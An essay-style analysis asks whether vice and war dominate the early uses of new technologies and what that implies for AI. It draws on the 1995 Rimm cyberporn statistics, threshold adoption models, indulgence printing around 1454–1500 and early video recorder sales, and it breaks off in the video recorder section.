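# What the first dominant uses of general-purpose technologies predict about AI deployment

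## The claim and the measures needed to test it

According to a popular account of technological change, people first use new inventions for sex and war, and respectable uses follow. Some writers add fraud and propaganda. Common examples are the printing press, the home video recorder, the early World Wide Web, drones and cryptography. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, writers have also applied the account to generative AI.

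A typical example is Fluido's *The Odd Things AI Makes Me Think About, Curiosity No. 3* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that points to adult entertainment and defence as sources of AI innovation. Jacobin's *Online Pornography Created the Model for Platform Capitalism* (2026), an interview with Patricia Nilsson, presents online pornography as having shaped how platforms hold attention and how users present themselves. The idea also has academic support. In *Pornography, videotape and the Internet* (2000), the historian Jonathan Coopersmith wrote that "like war, pornography has served as an agent of change." He argued that it drew buyers to video recorders, camcorders, the Internet and Minitel (a French online service older than the web) while these were still expensive, partly because these technologies offered more privacy.

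### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is only that such uses appear early, which is almost certainly true. *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, an American Heritage article that popularizes Coopersmith's research, reports that the Italian writer Pietro Aretino was living off pornography by the early 1500s, half a century after Gutenberg, and that a London dealer was caught in 1874 with 130,000 obscene photographs. But many other uses also appear early. Coopersmith himself told the magazine that sex is one of the first things people use a technology for, and that religion is another. Because the weak claim is true of so many uses, it does little to predict what people will do with the next invention.

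The strong form of the claim is that vice and war dominate a technology's early use, and that this early use predicts later use and harm. Coopersmith's work supports the first part better than the second. He found that as a technology matures and its price falls, pornography becomes less important relative to other uses, though not in absolute terms. If he is right, projecting the early mix of uses forward would have given the wrong later mix.

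Some proponents nonetheless use the claim to forecast. Brookings' *How sex drives innovation and digital regulation* treats tougher laws about sex as "leading indicators" of wider legislation, and advises watching the sex industry to predict technology rules. Its best example is film ratings, which began with worry over X-rated movies and later spread to video games, songs and music videos. But this forecast is about regulation, and it could hold even if pornography had only ever been a small share of what people watched.

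The management scholar Alf Rehn (2026), in *Does Pornography Occasionally Drive Innovation?*, accepts the weak form as a truism and doubts most of the rest. He asks whether pornographers invented technologies, created markets that others later entered, or moved in quickly after someone else. He finds little to no evidence that they invented anything. He questions whether they created markets by comparing pornography with sport. Forecasters expected fans to spend a little over $14 billion on the 2026 football World Cup, between a fifth and a third of the online pornography market. This comparison is weaker than it looks because both markets are mature, whereas a market maker matters in the first few years, when a small group of eager buyers can sustain a product.

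### Which of the cases are general-purpose technologies

Any forecast from old technologies to AI assumes that they are alike in some relevant way. Usually the assumed similarity is that they are all "general-purpose technologies", a term the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in a 1990s paper. Such a technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Bresnahan's *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (2012) keeps essentially the same three criteria. Steam engines and electricity are the standard examples.

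The printing press qualifies as a general-purpose technology only under a broad definition, because it has one generic use, copying text and images. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey offer two definitions. The narrower one covers technologies with many uses, and the wider one also admits a technology with a single generic use if most of the economy relies on it. They place movable type under the wider definition, which they prefer.

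The early web is easier to classify as a general-purpose technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the Internet among its historical examples, and the web can reasonably share the label, though it is one service running on the Internet.

The video recorder does not qualify as a general-purpose technology. It recorded and played television pictures, mostly in homes. It got cheaper and better, and it gave rise to the rental shop, but it never spread through most sectors or led to a run of inventions in them. The closest comparison in the economic literature is the light bulb. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the bulb as its example of an invention that raises productivity growth while people are adopting it, after which the effect fades.

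Cryptography and drones are doubtful examples of general-purpose technologies. Banking, telephones and online shops all use cryptography, but much of it resembles what Bekar and colleagues call a general purpose principle, an idea that people draw on to develop many technologies. Mechanical advantage, the principle behind the lever, is an example. Drones have improved quickly, and armies, farmers, surveyors and film crews all fly them. But a light aircraft or a satellite could do many of those jobs, and Bekar and colleagues require that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. They also treat general-purpose status as a matter of degree. On their account, the electronic computer clearly lacked it in 1950 and clearly had it by 1990, with no obvious moment of change, so drones may be partway through a similar transition.

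Generative AI has a better claim than either to being a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI meets all three criteria, and an OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, reaches a similar conclusion about generative AI from early evidence. Baily, Byrne and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026).

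"General-purpose" is a loose label in this debate. A device with two or three possible uses will almost inevitably have a dominant one, and finding that pornography was among them is little evidence about a technology with thousands. Bekar and colleagues also observe that general-purpose technologies typically start out crude, with a narrow range of uses, and that computers and the Internet surprised people by becoming general-purpose. The first uses of such a technology may therefore be a poor sample of the later ones, which would further weaken the strong claim.

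### Three meanings of "dominant"

A dominant use can be the most common one, with the largest share of recorded uses (its usage share). It can be the most lucrative, with the largest share of the money spent (its revenue share). Or it can be the most harmful. Harm is the hardest to measure because deaths, stolen savings and humiliation have no common unit, so anyone who ranks them has to choose weights.

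Arguments about vice and technology easily confuse what people spend money on with how they spend their time. The writer Patchen Barss, quoted in Digital Trends, points out that under 1 per cent of American households owned a video recorder in 1979, and credits the industry's survival to pornography buyers who would pay high prices. His claim is about money, so it could be correct even if those households spent most evenings taping television programmes.

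A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose customers of a new image-generation service make a million pictures in a month. They pay a cent for each party invitation, $2 for each product photograph for a shop, and $5 for each forged identity document. One forgery in ten leads to a fraud that costs its victim $2,000, and flattering product photographs mislead shoppers into wasting $20,000 in total.

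| Use | Pictures made | Money paid | Losses caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitations | 900,000 (90%) | $9,000 (4%) | $0 (0%) |
| Product photographs | 95,000 (9.5%) | $190,000 (85%) | $20,000 (2%) |
| Forged documents | 5,000 (0.5%) | $25,000 (11%) | $1,000,000 (98%) |

A different use ranks first in each column. Journalists could truthfully report both that hardly anyone uses the service for crime and that crime accounts for nearly all the damage it does.

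### The denominator problem

A share also depends on the total used as its denominator. Suppose a researcher looked only at the service's pictures of identity documents and found that 5,000 of 5,500 were forgeries. Forgeries would make up 91 per cent of those pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent of all the service's pictures. Both figures would be right, but quoting either without its total would mislead.

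Something similar happened with the Internet in 1995. Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of online pornography in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, and *Time* made it famous with its 3 July cover story, *Online Erotica*. *Time* reported that 83.5 per cent of the pictures on Usenet newsgroups (public message boards) that stored images were pornographic. Senator Charles Grassley then told the US Senate that 83.5 per cent of 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", were pornographic.

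*Talking Back to Time* (Rosenberg, 1995) explains that the 900,000 figure came from 917,410 pictures, descriptions, stories and film clips that Rimm had taken from adults-only dial-up bulletin boards, which were not part of the Internet. *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, an article by Declan McCullagh for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports a correction to the 83.5 per cent figure by the Vanderbilt professors Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak. Rimm had compared 17 newsgroups that he considered pornographic with 15 that he did not, and the 4,206 image posts he counted in the first set made up 83.5 per cent of a total of only about 5,000.

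The figure is much smaller when measured against other totals. *Time* had printed that pornographic image files were about 3 per cent of Usenet messages and that Usenet was 11.5 per cent of Internet traffic. Rosenberg multiplied the two and got less than half of 1 per cent. Rimm replied that picture files are large, so the true share of traffic was 2.5 per cent, and Rosenberg found this persuasive. Counting data instead of messages thus raised the estimate about sevenfold. Of 11,576 websites that Rimm examined, nine, or fewer than one in a thousand, had R- or X-rated sexual images.

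Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the EFF, likened Rimm's study to judging all print by the adult bookshops of Times Square. Even 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, a sceptical account in a Columbia University magazine, confused the totals by applying the figure of more than 80 per cent to the bulletin boards, which it described as a subset of the Internet. Grassley had cited Rimm's study in support of a bill to make it a crime to knowingly transmit sexual material to minors, but he dropped Rimm from a hearing's witness list after the criticism.

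Figures for AI vary in the same way. Baily and colleagues compare two surveys of American and international business. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey found 88 per cent in November 2025. The Census Bureau samples 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, whereas McKinsey's respondents come heavily from large corporations. The figures also depend on how often someone must use AI to be counted. Half of American workers told the pollster Gallup they had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

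### What kinds of record exist

Historians of early printing rely mainly on surviving objects. Libraries kept thick books while readers threw away notices and forms, so a count of surviving copies understates how much cheap, short-lived material was printed.

The evidence on how people used video recorders comes from owner surveys and sales figures. Owners may not admit to uses that embarrass them, and sales figures omit whatever people recorded at home. American Heritage reports that for a few years more than half of all recorded tapes sold were X-rated, a share that fell below 25 per cent by the mid-1980s. These are shares of recorded tapes sold, not of everything people did with the machines.

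Search logs record the queries that people typed into search engines on the early web. *From E-Sex to E-Commerce*, by Spink, Jansen and colleagues, used logs from the search engine Excite to follow how topics changed between 1997 and 2001. Its 1997 and 1999 sets each hold over a million queries, but each covers only one search engine on one day. Curiosity can also inflate counts of what people look at, as the sociologist Edward Laumann told *Time* about Rimm's download figures. He compared the behavior to drivers slowing down to stare at an accident.

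Government purchase records and export licences show part of the demand for drones and cryptography, but they miss secret programmes and most private buying. Cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, also have public transaction records. These show amounts and account addresses but not what the money was for, which an analyst has to infer.

Generative AI has the most detailed record of all because providers keep logs of their users' conversations. Each log covers only that provider's customers, and the provider may remove deleted chats and banned accounts before anyone counts the uses. Those chats and accounts probably contained a good deal of the misuse. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers may not appear in any provider's log.

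Hardly any of these sources measure harm. They count objects, owners, queries, purchases or messages. Evidence of harm has to come from victims, police and platforms, who can report only what they notice. Comparing the technologies therefore risks measuring one by its sales, another by searches and a third by crimes committed with it.

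## Theory: why some uses come first

Economists and historians have proposed several reasons, none specific to sex or war, why some uses of a new technology come before others. These reasons concern how much a buyer gains from a product while it is still expensive and crude, and how much else the buyer has to change to use it.

### Buyers who pay early prices

New products are usually expensive at first, so the first buyers tend to be the people with the most to gain. In the 1950s an answering machine could cost $800, and according to the historian David Morton, cited in American Heritage, the main home users were prostitutes. A missed call could mean losing a customer. Most households lost little by missing a call and had no reason to spend that much.

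In Coopersmith's account, pornography also benefited because the new machines made it private and easier to get. Someone who watches a film at home can avoid being seen at an adult cinema, so the buyer of the machine pays for privacy as well as the film. On this account, we should expect early pornography where a technology moves watching, buying or talking out of public view, but we have no reason to expect it in machine tools. Minitel fits, since its users could chat from home without showing their faces. American Heritage puts the sexual share of Minitel traffic at between a third and a half in the early years, before other uses grew.

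Coopersmith also gave the magazine a more general explanation: people use technology for whatever they want. That is hard to dispute, but it can explain any early use after the fact. Willingness to pay and the value of privacy are more useful explanations because a researcher could in principle measure them before a product goes on sale.

### Governments that pay for performance

Armed forces will often pay almost any price for performance. A missile designer who needs a very small circuit cannot use a cheaper one that does not fit. Ruttan (2006) argues in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* that military research and purchasing were a major force behind six American technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the Internet and space technology. He reports that defence still accounted for almost 80 per cent of semiconductor sales in 1960.

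Military orders can also cover development costs that civilian sales would not. In the late 1940s Boeing's engineers were considering a jet airliner but doubted that early sales would repay the cost of designing it. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707.

The effect on prices was probably more important. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, cites an estimate that the cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 per cent each time the total number ever made doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost to between 3 and 11 per cent of its starting level. Military orders let manufacturers increase production quickly, and the lower costs then attracted civilian buyers. Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit, which puts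 many transistors on one chip, with military sales in mind but mostly with its own money rather than the military's. Mowery compares the prospect of military contracts to a prize.

A new technology does not need the military as its first customer. Ruttan himself names electric power and biotechnology as exceptions. Private companies developed electric power, and biotechnology grew out of research funded by foundations and civilian agencies. The military was also prominent in all six of his cases, so they cannot show how often it comes first. A *Review article* on his book of the same name notes that it covers only the United States after the Second World War, and judges the research too casual to support its conclusions. The narrower claim about semiconductors is much safer because sales records support it.

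### Lead users

Early buyers may be a good guide to later ones if they have the same needs sooner. Most customers know too little about very new products to judge them. For market research on such products, the management scholar von Hippel (1986) proposed in *Lead Users* to study lead users, people whose strong needs today "will become general in a marketplace months or years in the future". He noted that they often try to meet the need themselves, so they can supply designs as well as opinions.

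Lead users are hard to identify in advance, because an eager early buyer counts as one only if everyone else later wants the same thing. The same buyer can also have some needs that spread and others that do not. The armed forces wanted small, reliable circuits, and nearly everyone else later did too. They also wanted circuits that survived extreme heat and vibration, which most civilian buyers did not need. By the 1970s, Mowery writes, chips built to military specifications often lagged behind civilian ones in performance.

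Something similar probably holds for pornography. Its buyers wanted to choose a film and watch it at home, and later viewers generally wanted the same, though most chose other films. Early use may therefore predict which features people will want better than it predicts what they will do with them.

### Uses that wait for other changes

Some uses come late because they have no value until the buyer reorganises. The electric motor is the standard example. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes steam-powered factories in which one large engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to rows of machines. Factories probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near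 the engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

Textile mills, clothing makers and printers were among the first to switch to electric motors, because they needed clean, steady and easily controlled power. In 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in American manufacturing, but that capacity totalled only a little over 15,000 horsepower, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. A study of those motors would have revealed much more about printers than about electricity's later place in industry. By 1929 electric motors supplied about 78 per cent of the power.

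The larger gains came when factories gave groups of machines, and later single machines, their own motors, and no longer had to arrange everything around a shaft. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent afterwards. Devine thinks electrification helps to explain the change, though other things also changed in those years. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had raised measured productivity so little by the late 1980s. He argued that offices, like factories before them, would need time to reorganise around the new machine.

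Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave a more general reason for the delay. Much of a general-purpose technology's value comes from the further inventions it prompts, and those become more worthwhile as the technology improves. The technology's developers and the people who invent uses for it each gain if the other invests first, so both may invest too little and too late. Until they invest, the technology is limited to uses that need no further invention.

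AI use shows signs of this. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records to study firms that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's workplace product. The amount of text and code ChatGPT Enterprise produced for these firms rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of the growth came from firms that already had it. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together, all of which a worker can do without anyone redesigning the job. The study concludes that firms are still learning how to fit AI into the way they work.

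### A threshold model

A simple model can hold most of these explanations. A person adopts a use when

value of the use to that person > price + set-up cost

In what economists call a threshold or probit model, people adopt a technology when its benefit to them exceeds its price plus its set-up cost. Set-up cost means everything the user must spend or put up with beyond the price, such as training, rebuilding or the risk of embarrassment. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes this model as the main rival to the "epidemic" model, in which people adopt a technology as they hear about it.

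Suppose a new machine is worth $1,500 to each of 100,000 niche buyers and $400 to each of 10 million ordinary buyers. Each person buys at most one, and set-up costs are zero for now.

| Price | Niche buyers | Ordinary buyers | Niche share of all buyers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| $1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100% |
| $300 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 1% |

The niche's share of buyers falls from 100 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though all its buyers remain. Their purchases may have caused the fall. If each machine costs $1,000 to make after the first 5,000 have been built, and that cost drops by a quarter with each doubling of total output, then supplying all 100,000 niche buyers brings it down to about $290. The seller can now afford to charge $300.

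Set-up costs change the order in which people adopt a technology. If ordinary buyers must also spend $150 on installation, their total cost at a price of $300 is $450, so they don't buy and the niche keeps its 100 per cent share. A factory that would gain $50,000 from the machine but must spend $80,000 on rebuilding will not adopt it even if the machine is free. It will adopt the machine only if rebuilding becomes cheaper or the machine improves.

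### What the model predicts

As the price falls, the early use should lose share, but it may still grow. If the cut to $300 also attracts another 100,000 niche buyers who valued the machine at less than $1,000, the niche doubles while its share falls to 2 per cent. This matches Coopersmith's finding about pornography.

Integrated circuits provide a good test because Mowery gives both the government's share and total American sales. The last column multiplies the two.

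| Year | Government share | Total sales | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | $4 million | $4 million |
| 1965 | 55% | $79 million | $43 million |
| 1969 | 36% | $413 million | $149 million |
| 1974 | 20% | $1,204 million | $241 million |
| 1978 | 10% | $2,080 million | $208 million |

Government purchases rose about fiftyfold while the government's share fell by nine-tenths. Consumer prices roughly doubled over the same years, so inflation explains little of the rise. Even here, the share depends on which total it is measured against. Ruttan writes that military demand dominated the semiconductor market well into the 1970s, but in Mowery's figures computer makers were buying more integrated circuits than the government by 1969. Both may be right, since Ruttan is describing all semiconductors and some of those computers presumably went to the armed forces.

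The model also implies that revenue will be more concentrated in the early use than ownership is. If the niche buyers paid $1,000 each and the ordinary buyers $300, the niche would account for $100 million of the $3.1 billion spent on machines, or 3 per cent, although it is only 1 per cent of owners. The gap is much wider if the niche also buys more extras. If its members spend $500 a year on recordings and ordinary owners spend $20, the niche supplies a fifth of the revenue from recordings. If everyone paid the same price and bought no extras, the niche's share of revenue would equal its share of owners.

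Value in the formula means value to the user, so the model does not account for harm to others, such as the victims of fraud or forged pictures.

### Complications from farm machinery

Historians have tested threshold models most closely on farm machinery. David had argued that a mechanical reaper paid for itself only on farms above a certain size. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* extended his model to cover the full range of farm sizes, and reproduced how adoption started slowly, sped up and levelled off between 1850 and 1870. Better reaper design explained more of the spread than larger farms or changes in prices and wages.

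But Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found that a surprising number of the early reaper buyers in the United States were small farmers. They could share a machine or hire it out, so they did not need enough grain of their own to justify buying one. In the example above, five ordinary buyers could split a $1,000 machine for $200 each, so they would enter the market long before its price fell to $300. Adoption therefore depends on the price of using the machine, which may be far below the price of owning it.

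Tractors show a different weakness in the model. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2018) found that early tractors spread quickly in the few kinds of farm work they could do, and moved into other work only after manufacturers had made them more versatile. Lowering the price of the original tractors would mostly have sold more of them for the same work. The niche may therefore come first simply because the early product cannot do anything else.

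### Where the model should fail

Consumer AI breaks the model's main assumption, that only the most eager buyers can afford a technology at first, because OpenAI offered ChatGPT free from its first day. If the machine in the example had been free, both groups would have adopted it at once and the niche would have started at 1 per cent. A chatbot can be offered free because its users share computers that hardly any of them could afford to own.

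When a product is free, the effort and expense of setting it up determine who adopts it first. That favours uses that only require typing a sentence, such as asking a question or redrafting an email, over those that require special skill or a reorganised workplace. Free access also leaves more for the epidemic model to explain, since people still have to hear about a product and work out what it is good for. Heavy users do pay for subscriptions or API access, so the prediction about revenue could hold even if the one about use does not.

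AI also differs in how much control the seller has. The maker of a video recorder could not see what its customers watched, let alone stop them. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers receives every request and can refuse some. In this section's theoretical model, a ban raises the set-up cost of the forbidden use. Someone who values that use at $1,500 will put up with a workaround that costs $200 in time and trouble, but not one that costs $2,000. A weak ban therefore deters casual users and leaves the determined ones, who may also be the most dangerous.

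Others will go to a seller that permits what the large companies forbid. Such a seller faces fewer competitors and can charge more, so the old pattern of a small group of eager customers paying high prices may reappear there. The forbidden use could then be almost absent from a large provider's logs while making up nearly all of a specialist site's business.

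## Surviving print and printers' accounts: the printing press

European printing with movable type began in Mainz around 1450, and nobody kept a tally of what the first printers made. Historians count the books and sheets that libraries still hold, then compare them with the few surviving invoices, letters and account books. The two kinds of evidence suggest different main uses for the press.

### Counting editions, including the lost ones

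Historians call anything printed in Europe before 1501 an incunabulum. The British Library's Incunabula Short Title Catalogue lists incunabula by edition, meaning copies printed from the same setting of type. *The 15cBOOKTRADE Project and the Study of Incunabula as Historical Sources* (Dondi, 2020) counts about 28,500 editions, which survive in around half a million copies. Dondi's team gave every edition a subject. Theology came first with 4,928 editions (17 per cent), followed by law with 4,480 (16 per cent), and grammar was fourth with 2,516 (9 per cent). Works written after 1450 made up 42 per cent of the editions, so early printers published many new texts as well as old ones.

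These figures leave out every edition that has vanished completely, and cheap single sheets vanished much more often than thick books. In *The Gutenberg Galaxy's Dark Matter*, Eisermann (2016) describes the account book of the Ripoli press in Florence, which covers 1476 to 1484. About half the editions in it have no surviving copy. The press depended heavily on short, topical items, and its more substantial books have survived fairly well. By contrast, only 6.8 per cent of the books recorded in a Venetian bookseller's sales ledger from the 1480s were titles with no surviving copy from the period. He dealt in books, so his ledger is poor evidence of how many prayers and ballads were lost.

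Historians can also estimate how many editions were lost from the number that survive in very few copies. In *The Shape of Incunable Survival*, Green (2011) imagines that every copy had the same 3 per cent chance of surviving, in which case most editions would exist in 7 to 18 copies today. But a huge number exist in only one, which suggests that many others have no surviving copies.

The bibliographer Neil Harris proposed a simple way to estimate how many editions have no surviving copies. Suppose that 400 editions survive in one copy, 240 in two and 144 in three. Each figure is 0.6 times the one before, so the figure for no copies should be 400 divided by 0.6, or about 667. Green and McIntyre, in *Lost Incunable Editions* (2016), show that real incunabula do not follow a steady ratio. They use a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher applied in 1943 to estimate how many butterfly species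 collectors in Malaysia had missed. The method allows for books often perishing together, in the same fire or the same change of taste. Their first estimates of the losses were still implausibly high, and they had to add an assumption about how much one printer could publish in a career.

The method works better when the items are alike. Researchers estimated that Jesuit theatre programmes from Flanders originally ran to about 3,900 editions, with a likely range of 3,165 to 4,442. Of these, 804 survive, which would mean about four in five are lost.

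### The first dated printing

The earliest firm date for European printing is 22 October 1454, according to Princeton University Library's *The Beginning of Printing in Mainz*. The date appears on an indulgence, a church certificate that remitted punishment for sin in return for a contribution. Pope Nicholas V had granted this indulgence to help the kingdom of Cyprus against the Ottomans. Paulinus Chappe, the Cypriot noble who organised the sales, used handwritten forms at first. In late summer 1454 he contracted with Johannes Gutenberg to print them in quantity, with spaces for the buyer's name and the date.

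Those spaces let historians date the forms so exactly. Gutenberg's shop had probably printed a Latin school grammar, the Donatus, by 1453 or a little earlier, but the surviving fragments are undated. Schoolbooks may therefore be an earlier use of the press than indulgences, which may only be the first use that can be dated. The Cyprus forms are also hard to classify. They could reasonably count as religion, fundraising or war finance, and the choice affects how well they support the popular claim that war comes first.

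No one knows how many indulgence forms Chappe ordered. Eisermann, in a chapter of Pettegree's *Broadsheets* (2017), reports estimates from 5,000 to 20,000 for the forms of 1454 and 1455. He also points out that the literary scholar Peter Stallybrass mistakenly applied a figure of 2,000 to these forms. That figure comes from May 1452, when Nicholas of Cusa authorised a prior near Mainz to distribute 2,000 indulgences in Frankfurt by the end of the month. Some historians have suggested that Gutenberg printed the 1452 indulgences, but nobody has found a copy.

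### Later print runs

Most scholars think that the average book edition had 300 to 500 copies around 1480, and that runs of about 1,000 were increasingly common by 1500. Dondi dates the first runs of 1,000 to the late 1470s. The larger indulgence campaigns involved far more copies than these book editions.

| Campaign | Forms | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nördlingen, 1480 | over 20,000 from one printer | the printer's letters |
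| Sweden, 1489 | 20,000 | a statement by the official in charge |
| Vorau, Austria, 1490 | over 50,000 sold in seven months | a record of sales |
| Montserrat, Spain, from 1499 | 189,450 | the monastery's accounts |
| Messina, Sicily, 1500 | over 132,000 | the printer's own record |

The monks at Montserrat had the printer Johannes Luschner move his workshop into the monastery. They ordered 142,950 indulgences for the living and 46,500 for the dead. None of the Messina printer Olivino de Bruges's 132,000 forms survive, and neither do any books from his Messina shop, so a historian who relied on library catalogues would not know that he had worked there.

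Governments usually ordered far fewer copies because they knew who would receive them. In 1482 Cologne's council sent 78 recipients a letter defending its conduct, and in 1485 Munich ordered 600 invitations to a shooting contest. Eisermann warns against generalizing from any of these numbers to all printing. Accounts survive for only some jobs, and a campaign big enough to need careful bookkeeping was probably not typical.

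### Which use came first depends on the measure

Theology is the largest category among surviving editions, and single sheets make up a small share. The Berlin catalogue of incunabula lists 2,650 broadsheet editions, equal to about 9 per cent of Dondi's total.

Surviving broadsheets are a biased sample too. In a survey of Spain in the same volume, Wilkinson, Ulla Lorenzo and de la Cruz found 1,175 broadsheets from 1472 to 1700. About 73 per cent were religious, and roughly 15 per cent of the total were indulgences. All 74 from before 1501 are indulgences, but this doesn't show that early Spanish printers made no other kind of broadsheet. In 1529 one Seville bookshop held 50,500 sheets of rhymes, 21,000 sheets of prayers and over 10,000 devotional woodcuts, and almost nothing of these kinds survives from before 1700. Buyers had more reason to keep an indulgence than a song. When researchers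 opened the tomb of Isabel de Zuazo in Segovia in 2008, they found 47 indulgences buried with her.

Indulgences rank higher by number of copies than by number of editions. Dondi multiplies the 28,500 editions by what she calls a very conservative 500 copies each, and gets over 14 million. At that rate, theology accounts for about 2.5 million copies. The five campaigns in the table add up to a little over 410,000 forms, so indulgences would overtake theology if their true total were about six times as large. That is a guess, but it is quite possible because no figures survive for most campaigns.

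Counting copies also gives a slip of paper the same weight as a Bible. The Nördlingen printer fitted four forms on each sheet. Luschner's order for 189,450 forms is the largest indulgence order on record. If he also printed four to a sheet, it took about 47,400 sheets, roughly as many as a 500-copy edition of a substantial book of 95 sheets.

Printers' income is the hardest measure to recover. The Augsburg printer Johannes Bämler received 36 guilders for 12,000 indulgence documents in 1480, or 3 guilders per thousand. Another Augsburg printer, Erhard Ratdolt, received 4 guilders for 420 copies of a city ordinance, more than three times as much per copy, though his sheets may have been larger. Indulgences were a lucrative use of printing, but mostly for the Church. In Halle in 1502, 2,600 letters brought in 617 guilders, or about 237 per thousand, nearly eighty times Bämler's rate.

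Single sheets were good business for a printer. Thomas, who writes about Wittenberg in *Broadsheets*, explains that printers could fit them between larger jobs and get a quick return, while a Bible tied up money for a long time. Single sheets may therefore have mattered more to a shop's survival than their share of its income suggests. No known set of accounts covers enough printers to show whether single sheets or books earned the trade more money.

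### The pamphlets after 1517

An observer in 1500 could have correctly predicted from the books being printed that religion would remain a leading subject of print. That prediction would have missed the more important change, that printers would soon be spreading attacks on the Church, which had been one of their best customers.

In 1517 Martin Luther challenged the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-Five Theses. Thomas describes the document as a broadsheet inviting scholars to a debate, and notes that no copy of the original edition survives. Wittenberg was an unlikely centre for what followed because it had only one commercial press. The town's first press, set up in 1502, had mainly served the new university.

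Print had already been used in some disputes in the fifteenth century. In 1499 the city council of Worms had 500 copies of an announcement printed during a quarrel with its bishop and clergy. A Leipzig professor's contribution to a theological dispute in 1492 reportedly had a print run of 5,000, the largest Eisermann cites for any fifteenth-century book or pamphlet. That figure comes from the people who confiscated and destroyed the work, and they may have exaggerated it. Both jobs were small compared with the indulgence campaigns and would have ranked near the bottom by number of copies.

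Historians often use very large numbers to illustrate the scale of the Reformation. Berndt Hamm estimated that printers in the German-speaking lands produced some 11,000 pamphlets between 1520 and 1526, and that about 11 million copies circulated, or 20 for every literate person. The second figure follows from the first if each pamphlet had a run of 1,000. Eisermann writes of such estimates, "I do not know where these numbers came from", and adds that the people who made them probably did not know either. If the 11,000 is even roughly right, though, printers in these lands produced nearly 1,600 pamphlets a year, while the surviving editions from all of Europe before 1501 average about 570 a year. Pamphlets were short, so these figures don't compare total output, but they do suggest a sudden change in what printers used their presses for.

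The number of copies was also a poor guide to a document's importance. The papal bull that threatened Luther with excommunication probably ran to 5,000 or 6,000 copies across more than a dozen editions, while Luschner had printed over thirty times as many indulgences for one monastery.

### Growth in cities with presses

The economic effects of printing were even harder to foresee from its early uses. Economists had found no sign of them in national productivity or income. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead, and identified 205 that had a press by 1500. He measured prosperity by population growth because hardly any wage records exist and people tended to move to prosperous cities.

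He first compared 495 cities, allowing for differences such as size, access to the sea or a river, and whether a city had a university or was a capital. Cities with early presses grew by 0.19 log points more between 1500 and 1600, and so ended the century about 21 per cent larger than similar cities without a press. In a second test, he followed 202 cities from 1300 to 1800 and estimated the advantage for the same century at 0.34 log points, or about 40 per cent. He found no significant advantage in the century before 1500 in either test.

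Printers might still have picked cities that were about to grow, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz. The method of casting metal type was a trade secret, and nearly all the early printers were Germans, many of them trained by Gutenberg and his partners or by their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. These cities grew faster after printing spread, but distance from Mainz had no significant relation to growth before then. Dittmar found no significant effect when he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg in the same way.

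This test gave the largest estimate, 0.58 log points, or 78 percentage points of extra growth, but also the least precise. The standard error is 0.29, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a tripling of population, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Most of the benefit went to ports. Among 45 ports, the 16 with early presses ended the sixteenth century about four times as large as they would have been without them, while inland cities showed no clear gain. Dittmar suggests this was because of commercial education. From the 1480s printers issued textbooks on interest, exchange rates and profit shares, and later manuals taught double-entry bookkeeping. These skills were worth most where merchants had cheap water transport. Only hundreds of such manuals appeared between 1480 and 1550, so a small category of print may have had a large economic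 effect. Dittmar also points out that religious conflict, which print helped to spread, may have cancelled some of the gains in Germany and the Netherlands.

Dondi includes Dittmar's work among economic studies that she thinks "build on sand" because their data on early books are too poor. Her objection is strongest against Dittmar's explanation for city growth, because it depends on what people printed and read. The growth estimates depend mainly on whether a city had a press, which historians know much better, although their lists of printing places still differ. Dondi counts 261 places where someone tried printing, but some early presses were in monasteries outside any city, so Dittmar's comparison doesn't cover them.

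## Owner surveys and tape sales: the video recorder

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in 1975. JVC followed a year later with VHS, a rival system that used incompatible tapes. As with early printing, the two main records of what early American buyers did with these machines suggest different main uses. Sales of recorded tapes point to pornography, while surveys of owners point to ordinary television.

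### How firm the sales figures are

By Coopersmith's figures, pornography's share of recorded tapes fell from over half to under a quarter by the mid-1980s. American Heritage doesn't name the trade estimates behind these figures, so they need checking against other records. His claim that sexually explicit tapes reached the shops in 1977, a year before Hollywood films, also needs checking.

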